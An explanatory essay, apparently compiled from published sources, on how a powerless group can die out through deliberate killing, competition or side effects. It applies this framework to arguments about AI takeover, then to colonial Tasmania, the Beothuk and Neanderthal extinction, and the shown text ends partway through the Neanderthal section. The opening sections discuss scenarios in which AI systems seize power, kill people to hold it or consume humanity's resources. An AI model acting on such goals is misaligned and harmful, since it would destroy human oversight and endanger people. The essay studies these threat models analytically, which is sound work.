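# How a powerless group can die out: deliberate killing, competition and side effects, from colonised peoples to advanced AI

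## Three routes from powerlessness to extinction

A dominated group is a population that cannot stop a stronger party from doing what it chooses to the group or its surroundings. Colonised peoples were in that position, and most wild animals are in it now. Some researchers in AI safety, which studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI, think humanity could end up there too, either because AI systems seize power or because people gradually hand it over. Some dominated groups have died out, while others lost most of their members and recovered. Domination alone is therefore not enough to cause extinction, which also requires something that kills the group's members or prevents births.

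A powerless group could die out by three main routes. On the threat route, the stronger party deliberately kills the group because it looks dangerous or obstructive. On the competition route, the stronger party takes the land, food, energy or income that the group needs, or outbids the group for it. On the side-effect route, the group dies from pollution, a new disease, waste heat or another side effect of activity that isn't directed at the group and doesn't require its resources.

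Extinction means that every member of the group dies and leaves no descendants. A disaster that kills nine in ten people is mass death, not extinction, if the survivors have children. "Existential risk", a common phrase in writing about AI, is a broader term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition also includes events that permanently and drastically destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if some people survive.

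### Power over and power to

"Powerless" is ambiguous, which causes some confusion in arguments about AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. It need not hurt anybody. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its good. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because whoever holds it can ignore the interests of the people under it. It counts as domination even if nobody uses it, so a group can be dominated for generations without anything bad happening to it.

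"Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, such as getting food and shelter, forming friendships or building a decent life. Bales calls losing this capacity "incapacitation". He also uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation as a whole. "Disempowerment" covers all of these.

Power over others is the only kind that requires a loser for every winner. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power to do many things, and her patients gain some as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about this "power to", since money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. If AI systems gain it, that does not mean that people will have less of it, and Bales shows that the quick argument from AI's gain to humanity's loss confuses the two meanings of "power". A longer argument can still work, because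 the stronger party may get its power by taking something limited, or may use its power to change the world in ways that make it less hospitable to everyone else.

Disenfranchisement does not necessarily lead to extinction. Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would have no say in the broad course of events but could still flourish. He does think that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard, because people who care about humanity's survival currently make many of the decisions that affect it.

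### Two tests

Farming gives everyday examples of all three routes. A farmer shoots a fox because it takes his lambs (threat). He ploughs up a meadow to grow wheat, and the voles lose their food and cover (competition). His fertiliser washes into a stream and feeds algae, which use up the oxygen when they decay, so the fish suffocate (side effect).

Two questions distinguish these routes: would the stronger party still act if the group were harmless, and would it still act if the group owned nothing useful? "Owning" here includes living on land or eating food that somebody else could use.

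| Cause of death | Would the stronger party still act if the group were harmless? | Would it still act if the group owned nothing useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | No | Yes |
| Competition | Yes | No |
| Side effect | Yes | Yes |

The farmer would have no reason to kill a fox that ate only beetles, and voles living on bare rock would keep their home. Neither change would help the fish. These tests show what could save a group. Surrender or disarmament may stop someone who kills out of fear, but it won't stop people who want the group's land. Living on land that nobody wants keeps competitors away, though their pollution can still reach the group.

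Writers on AI use these terms more loosely. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". By the ownership test that is mostly competition, since an AI with no use for the resources would not take them. Bales quotes a line of Eliezer Yudkowsky's about an AI that neither hates nor loves people but has another use for their atoms. That is also mostly competition, since the AI would be taking people's bodies as a resource.

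Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, sorts deaths partly by what the AI systems are doing at the time. One of his main reasons people might die is that killing them helps AI systems win or keep power, which is the threat route. Another is industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run industry, which includes both of the other routes. Solar panels laid over wheat fields would starve people through competition, while heat from the factories would kill them as a side effect, even if they had no fields.

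Side effects can wipe out a group without anyone intending harm, and the cause need not even be capable of intention. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, gives the example of an algal bloom, which feeds on sunlight and materials in the surrounding water and sometimes produces toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers. It suggests that fully automated companies could similarly form a closed loop, trading mainly with one another and having no commercial reason to look after the people outside it. In its scenario, arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen run down. This combines competition with side effects, since the industry might take the land for its own use and spoil the air by accident.

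A regime, or conceivably a machine, might want neither safety nor land, and kill out of hatred or because the deaths are themselves its goal. The two tests don't distinguish this from pollution, since being harmless or poor doesn't protect the victims in either case. A further test is whether the perpetrator would act the same way if the group had never existed. A polluter would, but this killer would have no one to kill. Because death is the purpose, killing for its own sake belongs under deliberate killing, as a variant of the threat route in which the victims pose no threat.

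A group can also die out without anyone being killed. If every generation is a fifth smaller than the one before, a population of a thousand falls to one in about thirty-one generations, even if everyone lives to ninety. Such a decline is usually a slow form of one of the same routes. Couples who cannot get the land or income to raise children are losing a competition, and damage to fertility from a pollutant is a side effect. If people prefer small families and nobody is pressuring them, domination is not the cause of the decline.

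Powerlessness contributes more to some of these routes than to others. The motive to kill out of fear ought to fade as the gap in strength widens, because a group that can do nothing to the stronger party is no danger to it. Bales makes a similar point about AI, arguing that a system has reason to control people only if it is strong enough to do so but still weak enough to fear them or want their labour. He calls that range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. However strong an AI becomes, though, it may still have reason to take what people live on, even where they "pose no threat and offer no opportunities".

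### Does lack of control imply a high risk?

That leaves the main question: does lack of control, by itself, imply a high risk of extinction?

There is a decent case that powerlessness alone does not lead to extinction. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, argues that an AI trained to imitate people would very likely not take total control and then let humanity die, partly because no human has ever taken total control. In the comments on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter named Matthew objected that no human has ever had the ability, and that counting on a system to stay weak is an unsound strategy in the long run. Another commenter asked how long a run this meant, and argued that people 500 years ago had little control over the people of today, but that this alone did not put them at high existential risk.

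The economist Tyler Cowen asked "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" in *Gradual Empowerment?*, his Marginal Revolution response to a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people might gradually lose influence to AI. He argued that any individual has almost no bargaining power against a whole society united against him, with or without AI. Yet societies rarely unite against one person, except for extreme criminals, because their members don't collude well enough to extract much. Cowen expects AI systems to collude no better, and those in China and America already seem unlikely partners. He therefore thinks lasting checks and balances are more likely.

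Ben Garfinkel points out in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that over the past ten thousand years nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, or that slavery would become common and disease much more widespread. While competition is strong or drift is large, no generation can choose the future. He suspects that people who fear "losing control" mean something more specific, for instance that even the most powerful humans would have unusually little influence over their own lives. He gives the example of the film *The Matrix*, whose inhabitants may have about as much control over the long-run future as foragers did twenty thousand years ago, but much less over their own lives.

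I think this argument is sound as far as it goes. Every past generation lacked control of the future, and humanity still exists, so lacking control cannot be enough to make extinction likely.

The comparison is a special case, though, because the people of 1526 lost control to their own descendants, who needed the same air and food and came to power long after their ancestors had died of other causes. Extinction means dying without descendants, so a group cannot go extinct merely by passing power to them. It could go extinct after losing power to a rival population.

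Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* covers the same history of farming but includes the groups that lost. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Nobody chose this, and the early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the foragers. The species survived with a new way of life, but any band that could neither move nor switch to farming died out. The reassuring examples are also subject to a selection effect, because they leave out the lineages that lost control and vanished.

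Matthew took the same position on the forum. He wrote that AI systems will probably become a growing share of the world and may threaten biological humans as industrial societies threaten hunter-gatherers. His opponent replied that people born before 1960 also hold a shrinking share of resources, yet face no great risk from those born later. Matthew answered that they face some risk, because the young could vote to cut medical spending or tax accumulated wealth. He added that he worried about AI only in the long term. Even in the case of ordinary ageing, the loss of power does harm through a specific mechanism, here a vote.

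The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers Cowen directly in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He agrees that no single body was ever in control, but argues that human preferences still shaped what happened, because power required human cooperation and things broke down when rulers denied people what they needed to live. Monkeys survive because many humans want them to, not because of checks and balances among humans. Mowshowitz also thinks collusion is irrelevant, and farmers can indeed empty a county of voles without any agreement with one another. Cowen's reassurance works best against a stronger party that has to act as one, but competition and side effects can wipe out a group without such coordination.

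The economist Robin Hanson, whom the forum commenter had quoted, would reject the contrast between descendants and rivals. He regards AI systems as humanity's descendants too, and thinks people should be as indulgent towards them as towards their other descendants, whose values will also differ from their own. This view concerns whom people should care about and doesn't address whether biological humans will survive. Anyone who concludes that humanity will probably die out because it has lost control therefore still has to explain how the loss of control would cause extinction.

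### Combining the routes

Suppose someone has estimated the chance that each route would extinguish a group: $p_T$ for threat, $p_C$ for competition and $p_S$ for side effects. To survive, the group has to survive all of them. If the routes are independent, its chances of surviving each one multiply, and the chance of extinction is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = 1 - (1 - p_T)(1 - p_C)(1 - p_S)$$

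With invented values of 5%, 10% and 2%, this gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 16%. Adding the three values would give 17%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which two routes would each have been fatal.

The three routes are often not independent, and one reason is that they can share a cause. Bales discusses AI systems with "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long times and large scales. Such a system might treat even minor human interference as a threat and might also take resources without limit, so its goals would raise the danger on two routes at once. Ignoring a shared cause can greatly overstate the total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stronger party is wholly indifferent to the group, in which case each route independently has a 50% chance of being fatal, and that there is otherwise no danger. Each route then has a 5% chance overall,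 and the formula gives a total of 14%. The true figure is under 9%, because the routes are dangerous only in the same 10% of cases, and more than one is often fatal in the same case.

One route can also set off another. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* warns that the fastest possible development would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people. John Clark Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back unless they lost all their power almost at once. Fighting back would make them a threat, so a disaster that began as a side effect may end in deliberate killing. Disease can likewise leave a group too small to hold its land. Someone who estimates each route as if the others were not happening will therefore put the total too low.

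The remedy is to make the later estimates conditional on the earlier ones. The chance of surviving threats is multiplied by the chance that a group that has survived threats also survives competition, and then by the chance that a group that has survived both also survives side effects. This product is correct however the routes interact. Assadi uses the same method for a different purpose, multiplying the chance that no world government forms by the chance that, without one, strong coordination between states fails, and so on. But conditional estimates are harder to make. For example, someone has to judge how a people that has just survived a war of extermination, with fewer members and less land, would fare against competitors who want its remaining land.

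## Tasmania, 1803 to 1876: competition for land that turned into killing

Tasmania is a large island off the south-eastern corner of Australia. People had lived there for at least 30,000 years, and the sea had cut them off from everyone else for the last 8,000, when Britain founded a penal settlement there in 1803. The British called the island Van Diemen's Land until 1855. The historian Lyndall Ryan writes in *List of multiple killings of Aborigines in Tasmania* that by 1835 one Aboriginal family remained on the main island. The others had died of violence or disease, or the government had shipped them away, apart from some who lived with seal hunters on the small islands to the north.

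The colony's sheep farmers wanted the island's grassland. Aboriginal people fought back as they lost it, and the colonists then wanted to be rid of them out of fear as well as for the land.

### A disputed starting point

Nobody counted the Aboriginal Tasmanians before the British came. Early settlers' guesses ranged from 7,000 to 20,000. Aboriginal Tasmanians lived in bands of thirty to eighty people, so one modern method multiplies an estimated number of bands by an average size. Scholars also use skulls, place names and the amount of food the land could supply. The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated 3,000 to 4,000 people, and N. J. B. Plomley, who edited the main eyewitness journals of the period, estimated 4,000 to 5,500. Keith Windschuttle, a historian who defends the colonists' record, puts the figure below 2,000. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land*, Nicholas Clements's 2013 doctoral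 thesis on the war of the 1820s, uses 3,500, while Ryan prefers 7,000.

If there were 7,000 people, twice as many died or were never born as under Clements's estimate, and the killings of the 1820s explain a much smaller share of the loss.

### Two decades of limited contact

Forty-nine colonists landed in 1803, when Aboriginal people outnumbered them by about seventy to one. In May 1804 soldiers, settlers and convicts fired on an Aboriginal hunting party at Risdon Cove, near present-day Hobart, and witnesses put the dead at anything from three to fifty. Colonists and Aboriginal people fought over game during a drought in 1806 and 1807. But Aboriginal attacks on colonists averaged fewer than two a year up to 1823. Clements argues that there were too few colonists for a war. As late as 1815 the island had fewer than 2,000, and only a few hundred of them had moved into the interior.

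The Aboriginal population still fell a long way in these years. Colonists and sealers brought gonorrhoea, which can make both men and women infertile, and Clements thinks lower fertility reduced the population by perhaps several hundred. Colonists also abducted women and children, which took away mothers and future mothers.

The evidence on epidemics is thin, and much of it comes from survivors. A woman named Luckerrermicticwocken told the missionary James Backhouse that she was the last of a band from west of the Huon River, in the far south. When Backhouse asked how the others had died, she coughed violently. She had then built a raft and crossed to Bruny Island, where another band took her in. Other Aboriginal witnesses described sickness that had emptied the same region, and Clements accepts that disease was the main reason its people died out. He doubts that it spread to the larger population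 in the east, because the bands on either side of the Derwent River seem to have had little contact.

He estimates that at least 2,000 people lived in the eastern half of the island around 1800 and about 1,000 in 1824. He assumes the population halved and checks this against reports of large bands, huts and smoke plumes in the mid-1820s. Henry Reynolds, another leading historian of the frontier, suggests perhaps 1,500 for the whole island on the eve of the war. On these figures, the population had fallen by more than half before the war began.

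### Sheep on the hunting grounds

Between 1815 and 1830 the number of colonists grew from about 2,000 to 24,000. The island had 38,000 sheep in 1814 and 680,000 by 1830, and the settled districts grew to cover almost 30% of its area. According to Honest History's *Ryan, Lyndall*, a summary of Ryan's later book, the purpose of this expansion was to produce fine wool for English textile mills. Both the flocks and the kangaroos that Aboriginal people hunted needed open grassland.

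Settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians were competing for the same land. Shepherds on new land grants wanted the people who hunted there to leave and needed nothing else from them. George Arthur, the colony's governor from 1824, reported to London the Aboriginal people's complaint that white people had taken their country, pushed into their hunting grounds and destroyed the kangaroo. As the game disappeared and hunting in the open became more dangerous, hungry bands increasingly raided huts for flour, sugar and blankets.

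Sexual violence was a grievance as well as land. Colonial men outnumbered colonial women by about six to one in 1822, and some frontiersmen used violence to get Aboriginal women and children for sex. Green Left's *Tasmania's Black War* calls this the war's main immediate trigger, and Clements also treats it as a key source of white violence. Land and sexual violence fit together fairly well as explanations. Abductions had gone on for years without causing a war, so they cannot by themselves explain why one began in the 1820s. But in that decade the wool trade sent thousands of men, most of them convicts, to live in remote huts on Aboriginal land. Abduction and rape help to explain which of these huts warriors attacked.

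### From resistance to a war of fear

Historians use the name Black War for the conflict that followed, which Clements dates from 1824 to 1831. Aboriginal war parties, usually of ten to twenty men, attacked huts and shepherds by day, and colonists attacked sleeping camps at night after spotting their fires. There were no pitched battles. The Aboriginal warriors soon learned that a musket took about thirty seconds to reload, so they would tempt a colonist to fire and then rush him.

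Aboriginal attacks in the east rose from 20 in 1824 to 250 in 1830, according to Right Now's *Reconciliation in Tasmania*, which counts 219 colonists killed and 218 wounded. The annual death rate among colonists was two and a half times that of Australians in the Second World War. So That We Remember's *december fourteen* calls the Black War the most evenly matched frontier conflict in Australian history, with fewer than three Aboriginal deaths for each colonist killed, even if 600 Aboriginal people died. It compares the war with Te Kooti's War in New Zealand, which killed 212 colonists and allied Māori and 399 of their opponents.

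Relative to population, the losses were far more unequal than three to one. Six hundred deaths would be more than half of the Aboriginal population in the east. Aboriginal warriors could terrify colonists on the frontier, but they could not stop ships from bringing more. The colony was growing by nearly 2,000 people a year, so in an average six weeks it gained about as many people as it lost to Aboriginal attacks in the entire war.

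Arthur at first placed Aboriginal people under the protection of British law. In November 1826, after a series of killings, he authorised settlers to treat hostile groups as open enemies and drive them out of the settled districts by force. In April 1828 he banned Aboriginal people from those districts, whose borders he never clearly defined. He declared martial law there in November, which allowed soldiers to arrest any Aboriginal person without a warrant and shoot those who resisted. In early 1830 he offered a bounty of £5 for each captured adult and £2 for each child.

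In her 2012 history of the Tasmanian Aborigines, Ryan also estimated the deaths in each phase of the fighting. Her estimates, given below, include killings that nobody recorded at the time.

| Phase | Aboriginal people killed | Colonists killed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1823 to November 1826 | 80 | 40 |
| December 1826 to October 1828 | 408 | 61 |
| November 1828 to January 1832 (martial law) | 350 | 90 |
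| February 1832 to August 1834 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 878 | 201 |

By her figures, the killing was fastest before martial law, at about eighteen Aboriginal deaths a month between December 1826 and October 1828. The rate afterwards was nine a month, when the bands were much smaller. The killing rose sharply after Arthur's notice to the settlers. In June 1827, for instance, colonists avenged three stockmen by killing at least 80 members of one northern clan. Mass killing was therefore already under way when martial law made some of it official.

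The colonists' motives changed as the war went on. Clements finds that early violence against Aboriginal people came largely from the pursuit of women, along with revenge and killing for sport. After 1828 the main motive was fear, and many on the frontier came to believe they would have no peace until they exterminated their enemy.

This fear grew while the real danger to the colony shrank. At the height of the war there were around a hundred colonists for every Aboriginal person in the east. That advantage did not calm the colonists, because a shepherd with one slow-loading musket could still face a dozen spears, and his risk of death depended on who was near his hut that morning. The colonists also believed that at least 500 hostile Aboriginal people remained in the settled districts after the campaign of 1830, when there were probably about a hundred.

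### The Black Line and the removal

That campaign was the Black Line. On 7 October 1830 some 2,200 soldiers, convicts and civilians formed a broken front more than 300 kilometres long and began walking south and east across the settled districts. Arthur wanted to push the hostile bands on to the Tasman Peninsula, which he planned to turn into a reserve. Rain, bad maps and steep forest soon opened gaps in the line, and the people it was meant to trap walked through them. They made at least fifty attacks during the campaign. By the time Arthur disbanded the line after seven weeks, its members had killed two people and captured two.

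Negotiation succeeded where the line had failed. George Augustus Robinson, a deeply religious Hobart builder, travelled the island with Aboriginal envoys, including Truganini, a young woman from Bruny Island, and persuaded the remaining bands to surrender. The last major group in the east, twenty-six people, surrendered at the end of 1831, and Arthur revoked martial law the next month. Robinson went on to remove the peoples of the west and north-west, most of whom had played no part in the eastern war, and resolved to use force if they refused.

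Surrender nearly ended the killing, but Aboriginal people did not get their land back. Ryan estimates that Aboriginal deaths fell from about nine a month under martial law to little more than one. The colonists had used soldiers because they feared the bands, and that fear faded after the surrender. The sheep farmers still wanted the grass, and now had all of it. Removing the Aboriginal people served both motives, since it got rid of a danger and a rival claimant to the land.

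The government sent the captives to Flinders Island, in the strait between Tasmania and the mainland, where they lived from 1833 at a settlement called Wybalenna. The settlement had a doctor, and convicts did most of the labour. The inmates could still hunt and hold ceremonies, though officials made them wear European clothes and attend Scripture classes. Many died even so. Clements counts about 200 people removed by 1836, of whom 73 had died by then, and 46 were alive when the settlement closed in 1847. Post-mortems and descriptions of symptoms point to pneumonia, influenza and tuberculosis, the kinds of disease that killed many people in other newly contacted societies. Crowding made these diseases worse, because an infection that might once have destroyed a single band could now reach everybody. There were too few births to make up for the deaths.

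Tasmanian Aboriginal people have living descendants, many of them through the women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. Counts of those who identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians range from about 6,000 to more than 23,000. Their supposed extinction became famous because newspapers and scholars took Truganini, one of the survivors, for the last of her people when she died in Hobart in 1876. Between 1803 and 1847 the population fell by well over nine-tenths. It then recovered from a very small remnant outside the government's control.

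### How much each route explains

The deaths in the eastern war are the easiest part of the decline to divide by cause. Clements estimates that the population fell from 1,000 in 1824 to about 100, a loss of 900 people. He attributes about a third of these deaths to natural causes, disease and feuds between bands, and the other 600 to colonists, though he allows that the true number could be as low as 400 or as high as 1,000. University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014), a review of his book on the war, repeats the estimate of more than 600 dead out of 1,000.

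Only about 260 of these killings appear in the surviving records. Clements argues that a full record would be astonishing, because the killings took place in remote country, few of the killers could write, and the government had vaguely threatened to hang anyone who shot peaceful Aboriginal people. Dozens of letters and newspaper articles from the time mention killings that went unreported.

He also has a good argument against an epidemic during the war. In February 1829 Gilbert Robertson, who led one of the search parties, came across miles of abandoned huts. The oldest camps could have held 200 people, but they had shrunk year by year, and those from the previous winter could have held fewer than 30. This slow decline fits a war of attrition better than an epidemic, which would have emptied the huts in a season. Colonists also often surprised Aboriginal camps at night, and they never reported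 finding them full of sick people.

Killing explains much less of the decline across the whole island and the whole period. If the population fell from 3,500 at the start to about 250 after the removals, Clements's 600, together with the 400 or more deaths that other historians attribute to fighting in the north-west, would account for just under a third of the loss. Ryan's figures of 7,000 people and 878 killings give a share of only about an eighth. Neither calculation includes killings before 1823, which nobody can count with confidence.

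Some of those killings fit the threat route only loosely, because men who shot people for sport or during abductions were not defending themselves. An eighth to a third is therefore a high estimate for the share of deaths caused by fear. Most of the remaining decline probably came from introduced disease and infertility, which are side effects, although the evidence for this part is the weakest. The deaths at Wybalenna belong partly to both routes, because people died there of disease after colonists had sent them there out of fear.

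Competition for land caused the eastern war, although hardly any recorded deaths came directly from that competition. Most deaths in the war were violent, and few witnesses described people starving for lack of kangaroo. Without the sheep, the population would still have fallen, because there would still have been sealers, abductions and influenza. But thousands of armed men would have had little reason to live in the interior, and the warriors would have had hardly anyone there to attack. Limiting the wool trade would therefore have been the first step in preventing the war.

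### Intent and the word genocide

Historians have argued about the killings since the war ended, and the prevailing view has reversed more than once. Ryan (2009), in *The long shadow of remembrance*, traces the dispute from 1835. The first writers, who had talked to settlers, believed that massacres were common. In 1870, James Bonwick described sixteen of them, with at least 300 dead. Five years later James Calder, a former surveyor general of the colony, went through the official files and said that about five settlers had died for every Aboriginal person. He blamed the population's collapse on tribal wars and disease. His account fit the common belief of the time that "primitive" peoples were bound to die out, and it remained the prevailing view until the 1940s.

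In 1981 Ryan thought that colonists had killed most of their victims in ones and twos, but she later changed her mind. Reynolds, relying on Plomley's survey of the documents, wrote in 1995 that perhaps 150 to 250 Aboriginal people had died in conflict with colonists after 1824. Windschuttle went further in 2002, claiming that massacres were rare and that more settlers than Aboriginal people had died. His book started a bitter public quarrel, the "history wars", and led other historians to re-examine the documents. Ryan reports that many of them now believe colonists used massacre as a deliberate strategy against particular groups.

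Whether this was genocide depends mainly on intent. The United Nations convention of 1948 requires intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part. Those who think the word applies can cite the night attacks on whole camps, the newspapers that called for annihilation, and the courts, which tried only one colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. Those who reject it point to the government's orders. Under the proclamation of martial law, soldiers were to spare women and children and use force only if nothing else worked. Sir George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, warned Arthur that a policy aimed at extinction would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. Arthur came to believe that exile was the only way to save the survivors from the settlers.

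The two sides are partly talking about different people. There is strong evidence that some men on the frontier wanted to exterminate the bands near them and tried to do it. The evidence indicates that Arthur and his superiors wanted the Aboriginal people off the farmland but preferred them alive. They kept to that aim knowing that extinction was possible, and they never enforced the orders for settlers to show restraint. The two sides disagree on legal and moral grounds about whether this amounts to an intention to destroy a group "in part", and a better count of the dead would not settle the question.

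### The Beothuk: displacement without a war

The Beothuk of Newfoundland, an island off eastern Canada, also lost their food supply to British colonists, but there was no Black Line or martial law. Estimates of their population when Europeans arrived vary, but a common one is 500 to 1,000. At first Europeans came only in summer, to fish, and the Beothuk collected metal from the fishing stations that the crews left empty each winter. Then settlers began to stay all year. Salmon fishing and fur trapping spread along the Bay of Exploits, one of the last areas where the Beothuk lived, and cut them off from the coast, where they got much of their food. Other Indigenous peoples were also moving onto their land.

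There was violence, though on a far smaller scale than in Tasmania. In 1811 a naval officer, David Buchan, reached an inland camp and left two marines there as a sign of good faith while he went to fetch presents. The Beothuk feared a trap and killed both men. In 1819 an armed party went inland to recover stolen goods, seized a woman named Demasduit and killed her husband, Nonosabasut. She died the following January. Officials had by then begun to worry about the Beothuk's survival, but the colony had never had agents or missionaries whose job was to deal with them. The last known Beothuk, a woman named Shanawdithit, died of tuberculosis in the town of St John's in June 1829.

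Disease makes it hard to say how much of the Beothuk's decline was due to hunger. European infections reached the island, and Shanawdithit's death from one is documented. Nobody knows how many others died the same way in camps that no European saw, or how many of them would have recovered with more food. Some Beothuk may also have outlived her. The authorities declared them extinct in 1829, but oral histories tell of survivors. If any of those survivors had children in neighbouring communities, the Beothuk had descendants even though their language and way of life were gone. The Tasmanians also had descendants while the world believed them extinct.

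The Beothuk were spared a military campaign because they could do the colony far less harm than the Tasmanian war parties did, but they still could not return to the coast. Competition can apparently destroy a small people with very little organised warfare, provided that they lose a food source they cannot replace and have nowhere else to go. The main difference between the two histories is that the Tasmanians fought for their hunting grounds and provoked a military campaign, while the Beothuk mostly kept away from the colonists and died with little notice from them.

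## Neanderthals: when a competitor displaces a population, and when chance finishes it

The Beothuk lost the coast to settlers who paid them little attention. When two populations live on the same limited resources, one can drive the other out without attacking it, a pattern ecologists call competitive exclusion. The best-studied possible case in human prehistory is the Neanderthals, heavily built relatives of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) who lived in Europe and western Asia for at least 300,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe.

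Researchers have to work out what happened to the Neanderthals from stone tools, bones, ancient DNA and computer simulations. Modern humans may never have had complete power over the Neanderthals, but competition can destroy a population even when the competitor lacks that much power.

### When one population crowds out another

The standard model of competition bears the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. A population on its own grows until it reaches the largest number its surroundings can support. In the model, each competitor counts as a fraction of an extra mouth:

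$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + a_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1 - \frac{N_2 + a_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the two populations, and $dN_1/dt$ and $dN_2/dt$ are the rates at which they change over time, $t$. $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their growth rates when there is plenty of room. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are their carrying capacities, the sizes each could maintain if the other were absent. $a_{12}$ measures how much each member of population 2 takes from population 1, compared with what one more member of population 1 would take. If $a_{12}$ is 0.2, five members of population 2 use up one place in population 1. $a_{21}$ measures the effect of population 1 on population 2 in the same way.

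Suppose population 2 has filled its habitat, so that $N_2$ is close to $K_2$, and population 1 has only a few members left. The bracket in the first equation is then about $1 - a_{12}K_2/K_1$. If $K_1 < a_{12}K_2$, this is negative and population 1 shrinks, even though it has few members of its own to feed. If $K_2 > a_{21}K_1$ as well, population 2 can grow even when it is rare and population 1 has filled the habitat, so population 1 dies out whichever population had the head start. If instead $K_2 < a_{21}K_1$, each population can keep the other out, and the one with the head start wins.

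Take $K_1 = 100$, $K_2 = 1{,}000$ and $a_{21} = 1$. If $a_{12}$ is 0.2, a thousand competitors take as much as 200 members of population 1 would, from a habitat that can support only 100 of them. Population 1 disappears. If $a_{12}$ is 0.05, the competitors take only about half of what population 1 needs at full strength, and it settles at a lower level:

$$N_1 = \frac{K_1 - a_{12}K_2}{1 - a_{12}a_{21}} = \frac{100 - 50}{1 - 0.05} \approx 53$$

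Population 2 has ten times the carrying capacity in both cases, so survival depends on how far the two populations' needs overlap as well as on their relative strength. The cut-off for $a_{12}$ is $K_1/K_2$, here 0.1, and it falls as the competitor's carrying capacity grows. Once $K_2$ passes 2,000, population 1 dies out even with an overlap of 0.05. A group that needs little of what its neighbours use is therefore safe only while something limits its neighbours' numbers.

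Exclusion can be slow, with deaths only slightly outnumbering births. If population 1 could grow by 0.8% a year in good conditions, a plausible rate for hunter-gatherers, and $a_{12}$ were 0.2, it would take about 500 years to fall from 100 members to one. The effect is the same whether competitors eat the food first or, in a market, bid up its price.

### Did modern humans have an advantage?

Neanderthals and modern humans probably exploited similar niches. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) reached this conclusion in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* by combining archaeological sites and dates with climate simulations to work out the conditions in which each population lived.

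The climate physicist Axel Timmermann compared competition with the rival explanations in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated Neanderthals and modern humans as they spread across Eurasia under the changing climate of the last ice age. In the model, the two populations ate the same food and a small fraction of them interbred, according to the IBS Center for Climate Physics, the South Korean institute he directs. He could switch abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off, then check each outcome against the archaeological and genetic record.

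Sudden climate swings seriously harmed Neanderthal populations in some regions of the simulation, especially northern Europe, but they did not cause the overall extinction. Timmermann got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food. He also points out that Neanderthals had already survived more dramatic climate shifts than those of their last few thousand years.

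His result depends partly on his assumption that the two populations had to share their food. The advantage he gave modern humans is also hard to interpret. The institute suggests that it might represent better hunting, higher fertility or stronger resistance to disease. If it was resistance to disease, many Neanderthals may have died of infections, which would be a side effect of contact rather than competition for food.

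Modern humans may not have needed any advantage to replace the Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, treated the two populations as equals and let chance decide which groups died out and which replaced them. Modern humans kept arriving from Africa, while no new Neanderthals arrived from elsewhere. Under a wide range of assumptions, this was enough for modern humans to take over eventually. Chance can also decide the outcome in the Lotka-Volterra equations. If both carrying capacities are equal and both overlaps are 1, neither population has an advantage, and small accidents determine which one survives. In this account the two populations still compete for the same places to live, but neither is better at it.

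Geographic evidence gives some support to competition as an explanation. A study covered by IFLScience found that Neanderthals and modern humans coexisted in places with enough plant-eating animals to feed both. More game would not necessarily have saved the Neanderthals in the long run. If it had raised both carrying capacities by the same proportion, $K_1/K_2$ and the eventual winner would have stayed the same, although a larger population takes longer to disappear.

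Neanderthals also seem to have lasted longest where they had no competitors. According to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, they survived in southern Iberia until perhaps 36,000 years ago, and modern humans had not settled there before then. One explanation is that the region was then semi-desert, with so few plants and animals that newcomers had little reason to move in. This may have protected the Neanderthals, though the scarcity would also have kept their own numbers low.

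### How a small population dies out by itself

Neanderthals were few long before modern humans arrived. Geneticists estimate their effective population size at about 3,000 to 3,900 for most of their history. That is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate, and it is usually well below the number of people alive. Neanderthals lived in scattered groups, and estimates of their actual number range from 5,000 to 70,000.

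Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, asked whether such small numbers could explain the extinction without competitors. They gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, so that inferior abilities could not affect the result. One of their two models calculated average growth from survival and births at each age. The other followed individuals through random births, deaths and matings. They ran this second model ten times for each setting, with starting populations of between 50 and 5,000, and each run covered 10,000 years.

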